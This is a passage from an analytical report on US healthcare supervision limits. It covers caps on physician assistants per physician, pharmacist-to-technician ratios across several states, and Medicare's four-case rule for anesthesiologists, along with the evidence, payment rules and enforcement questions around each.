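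The survey had no question about how experienced the PAs and NPs were. Fewer than 5% of the physicians contacted responded, and those who were worried about supervision may have been more likely to reply. Still, 84% of respondents considered supervision at their own workplace safe. Only 63% did among those who worked in community hospitals for contract management groups, which are companies that staff emergency departments.

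### Arguments over removing the caps

Supporters of removing the caps argue that they keep patients from getting care. According to Kidd, California met only half of its need for primary care in 2023 and will be short nearly 9,000 primary care clinicians by 2030. Under the old limit, a clinic with one physician and four PAs working at once could not add a fifth. But a cap restricts care only where physicians have reached it, and Kidd doesn't estimate how many had.

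PAs and NPs also may not move to the places that need them most. The South Carolina Medical Association's *Myth vs Fact Scope of Practice* maps where NPs and physicians worked after the state dropped its 45-mile rule, and both groups were mostly in urban areas. The association represents physicians, and its maps can't show where NPs would have worked under the old rule. Eastern Utah has 51 PAs per 100,000 people, more than the state average of 45, but central Utah has only 19. Removing a cap probably helps clinics that are ready to hire but does little for areas where PAs don't want to live.

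Another objection is that caps assume a new graduate takes as much work to supervise as a PA with twenty years of experience. Utah has no cap and adjusts for experience instead. A new PA works under an agreement with a physician for 4,000 hours, then with a physician or an experienced PA for another 6,000, and can then practice alone. The Utah office recommends cutting the total to 8,000 hours, partly because the state had loosely based the 10,000-hour requirement on medical residency rather than on safety research. But experience in one specialty may not carry over to another, so Utah requires a PA who moves to an unfamiliar specialty to spend 4,000 hours under a new agreement with a physician in that field. Experience is therefore a better reason to adjust a cap than to abolish it for everyone.

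The American Academy of Physician Associates wants each practice to decide how many PAs a physician works with (*PA State Practice Environment*, 2026). A physician who knows the PAs and their patients can make a better judgment than a legislature, but may not get to decide. Schreyer and colleagues point out that just over half of emergency physicians are employees and may have little control over how many clinicians they supervise. A legal cap gives those physicians grounds to refuse to supervise more than the cap allows. Schreyer and colleagues also suggest holding whoever sets an unsafe ratio liable for the resulting harm, which would address the same problem without a fixed number.

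The main argument for keeping caps is that each PA gets less supervision as the number of PAs grows. A physician with two hours a day for supervision can give four PAs 30 minutes each, but eight PAs only 15. Hooper Lundy, a law firm that advises healthcare providers, warns that California's higher limit may increase risks to patients for this reason. But a cap doesn't require the physician to spend those two hours supervising, and some physicians sign agreements and then don't supervise at all. Kansas guarantees some contact by requiring physicians to review every record in the first month.

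Another argument for caps is accountability. Florida makes supervising physicians liable for what their PAs do or fail to do, and it is hard to justify holding a physician responsible for the work of ten people if the physician doesn't have enough time to follow it. Opponents of caps can reply that liability already discourages physicians from taking on too many PAs, and that PAs who practice independently answer for their own mistakes. But liability can limit the number of PAs only if the physician is free to refuse them. The case for a cap is therefore strongest where an employer sets the number and the physician bears the liability, though even there the research doesn't support any particular limit.

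### The law in 2026

California's limit of eight has applied in every practice setting since January 1, 2026. The California Physician Assistant Board's *Insider* (2026) says the legislature intends to review how practice agreements work in other states, so the rules may change again. Employers don't have to use the higher limit, and Hooper Lundy notes that insurers may impose stricter limits. Counsel Stack's *Supervising physicians; scope of practice guidelines* (2026) lists no amendment to South Carolina's rules after 2019, so the state still had its limit of six.

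In January, the Utah office counted 24 states that required physicians to supervise PAs and 15 that required collaboration, a looser arrangement in which the PA takes more responsibility and consults the physician as needed. Five states let PAs move from supervision to collaboration with experience, and another five let them move from collaboration to independent practice. Wyoming required neither supervision nor collaboration. Massachusetts and North Carolina require supervision but don't cap the number of PAs per physician, according to the lists by Kidd and the Utah office.

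More states have since removed the required relationship with a physician, which leaves no supervisees for a cap to limit. News From The States reported that Maine ended practice agreements for PAs in 2026 and that Virginia did the same for PAs with three years of full-time experience. The American Medical Association opposes such laws and wants PAs to remain under physicians' supervision. Hassanein (2026) lists seven other states that had already dropped the requirement. Iowa is one of them, but the Utah office lists it among the states that still require collaboration after two years of supervision.

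Wisconsin made a similar change for advanced practice nurses, a group that includes NPs. Since September, these nurses have been able to apply to practice without a collaborating physician. But Reynolds (2026) cautions in *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* that they may still need one to bill Medicare.

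## Pharmacist-to-technician ratios and their revision as the work changes

Many US states limit how many pharmacy technicians one pharmacist may supervise at a time. These limits also affect the pharmacist's own workload, because the pharmacist normally checks every prescription a technician prepares. A physician, by contrast, may never see the patients a PA treats.

### Who does what

Under the Texas pharmacy board's rules, which accompany the Texas Federation of Drug Stores' *Petition for Rule Change* (2024), technicians do "nonjudgmental technical duties", such as typing prescriptions into the computer, counting tablets, labeling containers and loading dispensing machines. Only a pharmacist may interpret a prescription, review the patient's medicines, advise the patient and do the final check. The supervising pharmacist is also responsible for any task a technician does.

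If a doctor prescribes 5 mg of a drug and the technician types 50 mg, the pharmacist can find the mistake by comparing the label with the prescription. If the doctor wrote 50 mg by mistake, the label and the prescription match, and the pharmacist has to notice that the dose is wrong for this patient. *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* attributes 4% of medication errors to dispensing and 70% to prescribing. A pharmacist who has time only to compare labels with prescriptions could miss prescribing errors, the more common kind.

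### Headcount and checking load

Adding a technician can give the pharmacist more or less time for each check, depending on what the technician does. Suppose a technician fills 20 prescriptions an hour by hand, and the pharmacist spends 20 minutes of each hour on the phone and cash register unless a technician handles them. The pharmacist spends the rest of the hour checking prescriptions.

| Technicians | Their work | Prescriptions per hour | Pharmacist's time for checking | Time per check |
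|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fills prescriptions | 20 | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 2 | One fills, one handles the phone and register | 20 | 60 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2 | Both fill | 40 | 40 minutes | 1 minute |
| 4 | Three fill, one handles the phone and register | 60 | 60 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1 | Runs a filling machine | 60 | 40 minutes | 40 seconds |

A cap of two technicians per pharmacist would forbid the arrangement with four, even though it gives the pharmacist as much time for each check as the arrangement with two technicians who both fill prescriptions. The cap would allow the arrangement with one technician and a machine, which leaves the least time for each check. The machine may make fewer mistakes than a person, so a shorter check could be safe, but the number of technicians isn't enough to determine whether it is.

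A pharmacy can fill only the prescriptions it receives, so a looser ratio raises each pharmacist's load most when the owner employs fewer pharmacists. Until 2026, California allowed one technician for the first pharmacist in a community pharmacy and two for each additional one. A pharmacy with six technicians needed four pharmacists under that rule and now needs two. If the technicians fill 120 prescriptions an hour, cutting from four pharmacists to two raises the number each must check from 30 to 60.

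### How five states have set the number

*Pharmacy Technician Ratio Requirements* (Broughel and Yatsyshina, 2021) found that 22 states had no pharmacist-to-technician ratio in 2020, up from 18 in 2016. By January 2026 the number was 26, according to the Minnesota Board of Pharmacy (2026). States that still have a ratio have mostly loosened it.

| State | Limit per pharmacist | Main exceptions | Recent proposal or change |
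|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3 technicians | Separate rule for hospital inpatients | Raised in January 2026 |
| Minnesota | 3 technicians | One more per pharmacy if a technician is certified; others with the board's approval | Proposals to allow 6 or remove the limit |
| New York | 4 helpers, at most 2 of them registered technicians | Pharmacy interns; staff who only load medication carts | Amendment to allow registered technicians in all pharmacies |
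| Texas | 6 technicians, at most 3 of them trainees | Pharmacies that only process orders | Draft exemption for central filling |
| Mississippi (bill) | 5 technicians, or 12 if closed to the public | Additional technicians who are certified | Died in committee in February 2026 |

California's limit came from Assembly Bill 1503, which renewed the state pharmacy board's authority. The Assembly's version allowed four technicians per pharmacist, and the Senate lowered this to three, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). The California State Board of Pharmacy's *The Script* (2026) confirms the final maximum of three. Chain pharmacies had wanted a higher limit for years. A union of healthcare workers opposed the bill when it allowed four, arguing that pharmacists were already overworked and that weaker oversight would cause serious medication errors.

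Most pharmacists seem to have wanted a smaller change. The California State Board of Pharmacy (2024) received more than 4,510 responses to a survey of pharmacists. Those in outpatient pharmacies, including managers, agreed that one technician per pharmacist was too strict, and most of them thought two was right. The survey is evidence of what pharmacists think they can manage, but it didn't measure errors, and pharmacists have an interest in rules that protect their jobs. The limit of three is a compromise between what most of them preferred and what the chains wanted, much like the caps on PAs.

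Minnesota has also raised its limit. An older version of the state's law, reproduced by the Emily Jerry Foundation, allowed two technicians per pharmacist, and the current law allows three. A pharmacy can ask the Minnesota Board of Pharmacy for permission to exceed the limit, and the request counts as approved if the board doesn't deny it within 90 days. The board's rule still allows only two, according to its *Advisory Task Force on Technician Duties and Scope of Practice* (2025).

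In January 2026, a task force of pharmacists and technicians recommended, with the support of at least 90% of its members, that Minnesota either remove its limit on technicians per pharmacist or raise it to six. Nine of the 15 members worked in hospital systems and only four in community pharmacies, where much of the dispute about workload arises. The task force's advice does not bind the board, which had previously rejected removing the limit but was open to raising it, according to the Minnesota Board of Pharmacy's *Detailed Meeting Summary* (2025).

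The task force also wanted to let pharmacists supervise from outside the technicians' work area, and to let specially trained technicians do the final check on drugs that other technicians had prepared. Each proposal may be reasonable alone, but together they would remove the requirements that the pharmacist be nearby and check each product, and perhaps the limit on technicians per pharmacist as well. The main safeguard left would be the pharmacist's responsibility for the work.

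The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4966* (2026), introduced in April, would go further than the task force by forbidding the board to set any ratio, but it would keep the requirement for "personal and direct supervision". FastDemocracy's record of the Senate companion bill, *SF 5234* (2026), lists no action after April 29.

New York limits how many helpers a pharmacist can supervise based on what the helpers are allowed to do. The New York State Education Department's *Amendment of the Rules of the Board of Regents* would let registered technicians, who may help to compound drugs (mix them to order), work in all pharmacies instead of only those run by hospitals and similar facilities. A pharmacist could supervise two registered technicians and two unlicensed helpers, or four unlicensed helpers. In a community pharmacy, the maximum would stay at four helpers, but two of them could do more complex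 work. The pharmacist would have to stay in the immediate area and approve all the registered technicians' work before any drug is dispensed.

The Mississippi Legislature's *Senate Bill 2552* (2026) might have loosened the state's ratio, although it was described as a bill to establish one. Broughel and Yatsyshina list Mississippi's limit as three technicians in 2020, and the bill would have barred the state's pharmacy board from setting any limit below five. It would also have let a pharmacy exceed the ratio by any number of technicians if all the additional ones were nationally certified.

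### Centralized and automated pharmacies

A central fill pharmacy prepares prescriptions for other pharmacies, often with machines, and usually has no patients on site. The Texas Federation of Drug Stores, which represents chain pharmacies, asked the state to exempt these facilities from its limit of six technicians per pharmacist. It argued that barcode scanning and automatic locks prevent many errors, and that technicians have fewer questions because they do only a few tasks. Pharmacists there don't answer phones, advise patients or give vaccines, so they have more time to check and supervise.

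The federation also pointed out that Texas had already removed the ratio for Class G pharmacies. But according to the Texas Administrative Code's *Central Prescription Drug or Medication Order Processing Pharmacy (Class G)*, these pharmacies store no bulk drugs and dispense nothing. Their staff process orders, so the pharmacist has no filled prescriptions to check. A central fill pharmacy does prepare drugs, and checking them is most of the pharmacist's job.

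Fewer interruptions are a good reason to allow more technicians, but not necessarily an unlimited number. Suppose each technician in an automated facility can prepare 40 prescriptions an hour. With six technicians, a pharmacist who checks every prescription has 15 seconds for each. With twelve, the pharmacist has 7.5 seconds. Whether that is enough depends on which errors the machines catch. A scanner can detect the wrong bottle, but not a dose typed incorrectly at the pharmacy that took the order. The petition gives no error rates for central filling, so it doesn't show how many technicians would be safe.

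A February 2025 draft of the Texas rule would exempt central fill pharmacies from the ratio if they have no direct contact with patients. The federation had also suggested letting the pharmacist who runs each facility set its ratio, but the draft doesn't include this. Other states have raised the limit for such pharmacies instead of removing it. In 2020, Florida allowed eight technicians per pharmacist in pharmacies that don't dispense drugs, and North Dakota allowed five in pharmacies closed to the public and four in others.

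Fixed numbers can also become outdated. Texas has a special rule that allows five technicians per pharmacist at pharmacies that dispense no more than 20 different drugs. The rule helped these pharmacies when the general limit was four. The general limit is now six, but the special rule is still in the text, and its conditions no longer serve much purpose.

### Leaving the number to the pharmacist in charge

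The main alternative to a fixed ratio is to let the pharmacist in charge, who is legally responsible for how a pharmacy operates, decide how many technicians the pharmacists on duty can supervise. Washington State replaced its limit of three with this approach in 2019. The state's pharmacy commission had concluded that ratios based only on the type of pharmacy were arbitrary and could discourage new ways of working.

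A pharmacist in charge can consider factors that a ratio leaves out, such as a new trainee or a broken scanner. But the wording of the pharmacist's staffing duty matters. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy supports removing ratios, and its model law requires the pharmacist in charge to ensure "sufficient staff to safely provide services". An owner could read this as a duty to avoid having too few technicians, although the danger may be too many technicians per pharmacist. Washington's rule is clearer because it requires that the pharmacists on duty be able to supervise the technicians satisfactorily.

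California combines the two approaches. The pharmacist in charge sets the ratio but can't exceed three technicians per pharmacist. The law forbids anyone else to interfere with this decision, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *The Role of the Pharmacist-in-Charge* (2025) describes undermining a pharmacist in charge's judgment about safe staffing as unprofessional conduct, for which the board can discipline a licensee. Chain pharmacies must also post a notice telling staff how to complain to the board.

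These protections make it harder for an employer to overrule the pharmacist in charge, but the employer can still appoint a different one. If the pharmacist in charge allows one technician per pharmacist and a district manager schedules three, the manager has broken the law. If the company instead appoints a new pharmacist in charge who accepts three, the same schedule is lawful, and the board would have to prove that the company had put pressure on someone. A requirement that pharmacies keep staffing schedules for inspection would have made such cases easier to investigate, but the Senate removed it.

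Legal responsibility gives the pharmacist in charge a reason to resist unsafe staffing. A California court held in 2015 that the board could discipline a pharmacist in charge for inventory violations without proving that the pharmacist knew about them. But the pharmacist in charge may not control the pharmacy in practice. In some of the board's investigations, pharmacists said they would have dispensed a drug if the pharmacy's computer system had not prevented them. The fixed maximum of three technicians per pharmacist at least limits how many an employer can press a pharmacist to supervise.

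### Evidence on errors, workload and access

In a study published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Broughel and Yatsyshina argue for relaxing the ratios. They argue that a pharmacist without enough help spends time on routine tasks instead of patients, and that states without ratios do not appear to be less safe. The study is a useful survey of state rules, but it doesn't compare error rates between states. They also count South Dakota among the states that relaxed their rules, although their table shows its hospitals going from no limit to a limit of three.

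The researchers found little or no academic evidence that pharmacist-to-technician ratios protect the public. This is a fair criticism of the ratios, but a lack of studies doesn't show that removing them is safe. At least seven states loosened or suspended their ratios during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the researchers report no sign of greater risk to patients. But the pandemic changed what pharmacies did and how many staff were absent, so this experience is a poor test of the ratios.

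Research on workload gives some reason for caution. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey of Nebraska pharmacists, a third said they had been involved in at least one error in the previous six months. They attributed most of the problems to heavy workloads that made them rush their checks. These are their own explanations, and the survey doesn't show whether more technicians would have relieved the pressure or increased it.

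*Identifying dispensing errors in pharmacies in a medical science school* found errors in about 2.1% of prescriptions at a hospital complex in Trinidad and Tobago. The rate was 2.6% in the adult outpatient pharmacy and 1.2% in the inpatient pharmacy. The outpatient pharmacy served an average of 254 patients in eight hours with at most four pharmacists, or about eight patients per pharmacist per hour. Overload could explain the higher outpatient rate, but the pharmacies also handled different patients and prescriptions.

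The effect on access to pharmacies is just as uncertain. California's board estimated in 2024 that the state had more than 100 areas without a pharmacy nearby, and that the number of licensed pharmacies had fallen by 7% in three years. Allowing more technicians per pharmacist lets owners replace some pharmacists with cheaper technicians, which might keep a struggling pharmacy open. But the board attributed the closures to market forces rather than the ratio, and insurers' low payments would remain a problem under any limit.

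None of these studies compares errors before and after a state changed its ratio. Such a comparison would need data on how many prescriptions each pharmacist checked and how many technicians were on duty. It may be possible in California, where a 2023 law requires community pharmacies to report medication errors, as Hinshaw & Culbertson's *California Expands "No Pharmacist Left Alone" Pharmacy Staffing Requirements* explains. Reports from before and after January 2026 could show whether errors rose where pharmacies added technicians. However, pharmacies might also get better at reporting errors over that period, which would make the new limit look more dangerous than it is.

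## Anesthesiologists directing up to four cases: a cap tied to required tasks

Medicare's rule for anesthesiologists combines a limit of four concurrent cases with a list of tasks the anesthesiologist must carry out for every patient. A cap alone, like those on PAs or pharmacy technicians, limits how many people someone supervises but doesn't guarantee that much supervision takes place. Typically, a nurse anesthetist, a registered nurse trained to give anesthesia, stays with the patient throughout the operation. The anesthesiologist, a physician, moves between several operating rooms, a role Medicare calls medical direction.

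### The seven tasks

The rule is section 415.110 of Medicare's regulations, which appears in eCFR's *Part 415*, the government's online edition. For each patient, the anesthesiologist must:

1. examine and evaluate the patient before anesthesia
2. prescribe the anesthesia plan
3. personally take part in the most demanding parts of the plan, including induction (putting the patient under) and emergence (waking the patient) where they apply
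4. make sure that a qualified person performs any part of the plan that the anesthesiologist doesn't
5. monitor the anesthesia at frequent intervals
6. stay physically present and available to diagnose and treat emergencies immediately
7. provide the care the patient needs after anesthesia

The third task is the hardest to fit into a full schedule because the anesthesiologist must be in a particular room at a particular time. The words "if applicable" date from 1999. According to the Medicare Carriers Manual's *Payment Conditions for Anesthesiology Services*, an older set of instructions, the original rule assumed general anesthesia, but numbing only part of the body had since become more common.

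The anesthesiologist must also document the work in the patient's record, including the examination, the care after anesthesia and presence at the most demanding moments. Colleagues in the same practice can divide the tasks if the record identifies each of them. For example, one can examine the patient and another can direct the anesthesia.

An anesthesiologist directing cases can't ordinarily treat other patients. But CMS's *Payment for Moderate Sedation Services* (2017), an update to the claims manual by the agency that runs Medicare, allows some exceptions. The anesthesiologist may deal with a short emergency nearby, give an epidural for labor pain, check on a woman in labor from time to time, receive the next surgical patients, see patients in the recovery room and handle scheduling. The anesthesiologist may not leave the operating area for more than a short time, and so must stay much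 closer to the work than a physician in Kansas, who can supervise a PA by telephone.

The limit is four cases regardless of how sick the patients are or how experienced the nurse anesthetists are.

### How Medicare counts overlapping cases

Medicare counts concurrent cases. For each procedure, it uses the largest number of cases the anesthesiologist was directing at any moment during that procedure. The older manual gives an example with five procedures in one morning.

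| Procedure | Time | Most cases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8:00 to 8:20 | 2 (A and B) |
| B | 8:10 to 8:45 | 2 (A and B, then B and C) |
| C | 8:30 to 9:15 | 3 (C, D and E) |
| D | 9:00 to 12:00 | 3 (C, D and E) |
| E | 9:10 to 9:55 | 3 (C, D and E) |

Procedures C, D and E overlap for five minutes, but each counts as one of three concurrent cases for its whole length. By the same method, if an anesthesiologist directs four cases from 8:00 to 10:00 and a fifth begins at 9:58, the two-minute overlap puts all five over the four-case limit.

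Patients with insurance other than Medicare also count toward the four-case limit. To avoid unequal care, many hospitals don't tell staff which insurance a patient has, so they apply Medicare's rules to everyone.

### What Medicare pays for a fifth case or a missed task

The rule is a condition of payment. It allows an anesthesiologist to take a fifth case, but Medicare then pays much less for the work. Medicare measures anesthesia in units. Each type of procedure has a base value, and every 15 minutes adds one unit. Medicare multiplies the total by a local dollar rate. A two-hour operation with a base value of 7 is worth 15 units.

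| Anesthesiologist's role | Payment to the anesthesiologist per case |
|---|---|
| Performs the anesthesia alone | 15 units |
| Directs two to four cases and does all seven tasks | 7.5 units |
| Oversees five or more cases | 3 units, or 4 with proof of presence at induction |

The anesthesiologist earns 30 units for four such cases. If a fifth overlaps with them, the anesthesiologist earns only three units per case, for a total of 15, or 20 if the anesthesiologist attended every induction. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the three units pay for the anesthesiologist's involvement before surgery.

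Payment is less clear when the anesthesiologist misses a required task. Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, classes such a case as "medical supervision", the category that earns three units. If the anesthesiologist leaves the area for too long or is occupied by a long emergency, CMS tells these companies not to pay under the fee schedule.

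Before 1994, Medicare also discouraged anesthesiologists from directing many cases at once, even within the limit. It cut the base units for each procedure by 10% when an anesthesiologist directed two at once, 25% for three and 40% for four. If each procedure had a base value of ten, three earned 22.5 base units and four earned 24, so the fourth added only 1.5, plus payment for time. Medicare now pays the same 50% rate for two, three or four cases, so a fourth case adds as much income as a second.

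### When two patients need the anesthesiologist at once

An anesthesiologist can have enough time for four patients on average and still be unable to help two of them at the same moment. Suppose each of *n* rooms needs the anesthesiologist for a share *p* of the time, independently of the others. The chance that no room needs the anesthesiologist at a given moment is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that exactly one does is *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). The chance that two or more do is what remains:

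1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

| Rooms | Chance of a conflict if *p* = 0.15 | Chance of a conflict if *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 36% |
| 3 | 6% | 65% |
| 4 | 11% | 82% |

Going from two rooms to four doubles the work but makes a conflict almost five times as likely when *p* is 0.15, because four rooms form six pairs that can conflict, while two form one. The required tasks in four rooms would take up only 60% of the anesthesiologist's time, but for 11% of a ten-hour day, or 66 minutes, at least two patients would need the anesthesiologist at once.

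Hospitals make conflicts more likely by starting many operations at the same time each morning. The rooms are then no longer independent, and each is far more likely to need the anesthesiologist than later in the day. If all four patients are ready for induction at 7:30, a conflict is certain. The last column shows how quickly conflicts increase as *p* rises.

Conflicts are less likely when anesthesiologists can help in each other's rooms. If two anesthesiologists have three rooms each, *p* is 0.15, and neither can enter the other's rooms, the chance that at least one has a conflict is about 12%. If they share all six rooms, a conflict requires three patients to need help at once, and the chance falls to about 5%, even though there are still three rooms per anesthesiologist.

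### Testing the ratios on a real hospital's schedule

Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, used a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital to estimate how often such conflicts would occur. They first defined the "critical portions" of each case as those when an anesthesiologist had to be present. Induction ran from the patient's arrival in the room until three minutes after staff placed the breathing tube. They also counted emergence, turning a patient over, giving some injections, placing some lines, and prolonged dangerous readings such as low oxygen.

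For each of 202 days, they then found the largest number of critical portions that overlapped for at least five minutes. With one anesthesiologist for every two rooms, the hospital would have 12, so a day had a "supervision lapse" if 13 or more patients needed one at once. With one for every three rooms, it would have eight, so a lapse required only nine patients. They assumed that any free anesthesiologist could help in any room, which makes lapses less frequent than if each covered only certain rooms.

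Even so, there would have been at least one lapse on 35% of days with two rooms per anesthesiologist and on 99% of days with three. The researchers didn't test four rooms, Medicare's limit, but that would have left six anesthesiologists instead of eight, so lapses would have occurred on at least as many days. An earlier French simulation by Paoletti and Marty estimated lapses on 14% to 87% of days at two rooms each. The risk was highest for short operations and small surgical suites.

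Critical portions peaked at or before 8:00 a.m. on at least 96% of days. When the researchers left out those early conflicts, as if the hospital had staggered its start times or brought in extra anesthesiologists, the share of days with lapses at three rooms per anesthesiologist fell from 99% to 14%. But it rose to 62% if the hospital had no additional staff to cover breaks, mostly at lunch. At two rooms per anesthesiologist, the share was 0% with break cover and 2% without it. A hospital that moves from two rooms to three would therefore have to spend some of the savings on break cover, much as California's hospitals did to meet their nurse ratios.

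The anesthesiologists Abouleish and Stead disputed the word "lapse", arguing that the study had found overlaps in a schedule and had not observed any failure of care, since in practice a case may wait until the anesthesiologist is free. Officers of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) added in a letter to the same journal that a delayed induction is an inconvenience, whereas an anesthesiologist's absence during a dangerous change in the patient's condition is a safety problem.

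This criticism is largely fair. Dangerous readings made up only about 15% of the critical minutes, so most conflicts were over tasks that could wait. But the delays can be long. The critical portion of a first case lasted 22 minutes on average, so if one anesthesiologist has four patients scheduled for 7:30 and gets no help from colleagues, the last one waits more than an hour. Even if each induction takes ten minutes of the anesthesiologist's time, the last patient waits half an hour. The cap permits this schedule, although the anesthesiologist can't both start every case on time and do every required task.

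### Complications as overlap increases

*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) examined whether patients do worse when their anesthesiologist covers more operations at once. The study began with 866,453 adults who had major surgery, other than heart surgery, at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The researchers used anesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations each patient's anesthesiologist was covering. They then matched patients on health, operation and hospital, which left 578,815 patients.

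The outcome combined death within 30 days with six kinds of major complication: cardiac, respiratory, gastrointestinal, urinary, bleeding and infectious.

| Average number of overlapping operations | Patients | Death or major complication | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | 1 (comparison group) |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) |
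| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |

The other 48,555 patients had an anesthesiologist who covered only their operation. Compared with the first group in the table, about two more patients per 1,000 died or had a major complication in the second group, and about seven more in the third. Most of the increase therefore came when anesthesiologists covered an average of more than three operations. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* gives an odds ratio of 1.10 (1.04 to 1.16) for the third group compared with the second.

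No comparable study seems to exist for caps on PAs or pharmacy technicians, but this one has important limits. It compares patients under different staffing levels that the researchers didn't assign. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that anesthesiologists think covering four rooms "should be reserved for situations where we think it's safe". If hospitals do this, the busiest anesthesiologists get the safest patients, and any differences between patients that the matching missed would hide some of the harm. But hospitals that routinely use four rooms per anesthesiologist may also economize on other staff, which would make the harm from covering four rooms look larger than it is.

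The records also show who was responsible for a patient but not who was in the room. An anesthesiologist who covers four rooms for the first hour of a four-hour operation and two rooms afterward averages 2.5 rooms, and that average doesn't show whether a conflict occurred during the first induction. The study therefore can't establish whether missed tasks caused the additional complications. Some of these, such as urinary complications, may have little to do with the anesthesiologist's presence, and because the study combines them with deaths, it's unclear how much of the increase was in deaths.

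The researchers excluded cases in which the anesthesiologist worked alone or doctors in training did a quarter or more of the work. They had no cases with more than four overlapping operations. Their results are a reason to prefer two or three cases to four, but they don't show what happens at five or whether medical direction is better than none.

### Nurse anesthetists working without medical direction

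Nurse anesthetists deny that they need an anesthesiologist's direction. Their professional association, the American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology (AANA), calls them "autonomous practitioners". In 2024, AANA objected when a Department of Veterans Affairs official testified that nurse anesthetists needed "ultimate supervision" from anesthesiologists.

Medicare's payment rules partly support this position. CMS's *NCCI Policy Manual* (2017) recognizes that nurse anesthetists may work independently, or under an anesthesiologist or the person performing the operation. Anesthesiologist assistants, a separate profession, must work under an anesthesiologist. Medicare generally pays hospitals for nurse anesthetists' work only if a physician supervises them, but states have been able to opt out of this requirement since 2001. The Hill's *Docs slam new report urging end of physician supervision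 for nurse anesthetists* reported that 15 had done so by the time the research institute RTI compared their patients with those in other states.

AANA paid for RTI's 2010 study, "No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians". The American Medical Association called its conclusions flawed, according to Becker's ASC's *AMA Calls Study of CRNAs as Sole Provider of Anesthesia Services "Flawed"*. In Becker's ASC's *ASA President Offers 6 Observations on Study of CRNAs*, the ASA's president objected that the study identified independent work by a billing code, QZ, that overstates how often nurse anesthetists work alone, and that it didn't separate complications of anesthesia from those of surgery. Both problems would make a real difference between the two groups harder to see.

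AANA (2020) also cites a 2016 study in *Medical Care*, which found that state restrictions on nurse anesthetists had no measurable effect on anesthesia complications, and a Cochrane review, which AANA describes as finding no differences in care. But the review found no randomized trials and could not determine whether either kind of care was superior. Anesthesiologists cite a study of Medicare patients in Pennsylvania by Silber and colleagues (2000), which found about 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 patients when no anesthesiologist had directed the care. That study also relied on billing records. When AANA staff and nurse anesthetists published a new review in 2019, ASA (2019) dismissed it as repackaged advocacy with no new studies.

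Each side thus has a financial interest in the answer and uses data that can't reliably show who was in the room. If nurse anesthetists do as well alone as under direction, it is puzzling that patients in the study by Burns and colleagues did worse when the anesthesiologist had more cases. Perhaps a team that relies on an anesthesiologist does worse when that person is busy elsewhere, while a nurse anesthetist who expects to work alone plans accordingly. Differences between patients or hospitals may also distort one of the two sets of results.

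The nurse anesthetist's experience may also affect how much supervision a case needs. Some of Epstein and Dexter's colleagues thought an anesthesiologist didn't need to attend induction in a straightforward case with an experienced nurse anesthetist, as long as one was immediately available. The ASA's officers replied that this did not reflect the American standard of care.

### False records and the code that avoids the rule

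Anesthesiologists make the records that determine their own pay, so one who misses a required task has a financial reason to record it as done. In the two-hour example, a complete record pays 7.5 units, while an honest record of a missed induction pays three.

Routine checks are better at detecting excess cases than skipped tasks. CMS tells the companies that process claims to look for excessive numbers of concurrent cases and to review samples of claims for four or fewer. They may ask for the names of the procedures and the anesthetists, which can reveal a fifth case but not whether the anesthesiologist was present when a patient woke up. Anesthesiologists who can't provide these names must submit documentation with every later claim before Medicare will pay.

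The False Claims Act lets the government recover money and penalties from anyone who knowingly submits false claims to it, and lets private whistleblowers sue on its behalf. In *United States ex rel. Donegan v. Anesthesia Associates of Kansas City*, a whistleblower alleged that a practice had billed for medical direction although its anesthesiologists were not in the operating room during emergence. The practice replied that emergence continues in the recovery room, where its anesthesiologists did see patients. In 2016 a federal appeals court found the term "emergence" ambiguous and the practice's interpretation reasonable, so the claims were not knowingly false. The required task was too vague to enforce in that case, although the limit of four was clear. This defense is harder now because the Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case about pharmacy prices, that whether a defendant knowingly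 submitted a false claim depends on what the defendant actually believed.

Electronic records provide better evidence of presence, since they can show whether one anesthesiologist was listed at two inductions in the same minute. The people under supervision can also report on it. At the University of Iowa, doctors in training rate the anesthesiologists they worked with the day before, usually in less than a minute. One of the nine items is whether the anesthesiologist was present at critical moments such as induction. *Patient and Operational Factors Do Not Substantively Affect the Annual Departmental Quality* (Dexter, Hindman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 40,718 of these ratings and found that the type of case and the patients' health hardly affected them. A low score is therefore unlikely to be due only to difficult patients. The ratings are confidential, which makes honest answers more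 likely, but if a hospital used them to decide payments, everyone involved would have a reason to inflate them.

A practice can also legally avoid the seven tasks by billing under the QZ code, which means that a nurse anesthetist worked without medical direction. When an anesthesiologist directs the two-hour case, Medicare pays each of them 7.5 units. Under QZ, the nurse anesthetist's fee is based on all 15 units and the anesthesiologist gets nothing. A practice that employs both on salary receives about the same amount either way, but under QZ it doesn't have to limit the anesthesiologist to four cases, have them present at induction or document the tasks. An anesthesiologist who depends on fees for medical direction would lose income, so the incentive to use QZ depends on who employs whom.

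When a case is billed under QZ, an anesthesiologist may still be in the building and help when needed, which is why the ASA's president said the code overstates independent practice. A practice may use QZ honestly after an anesthesiologist misses a patient's emergence from anesthesia, or routinely so that one anesthesiologist can loosely oversee eight rooms. The claim looks the same either way, so Medicare's records can't show how many patients an anesthesiologist was covering.

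## How near the supervisor must be: Medicare's general, direct and personal supervision

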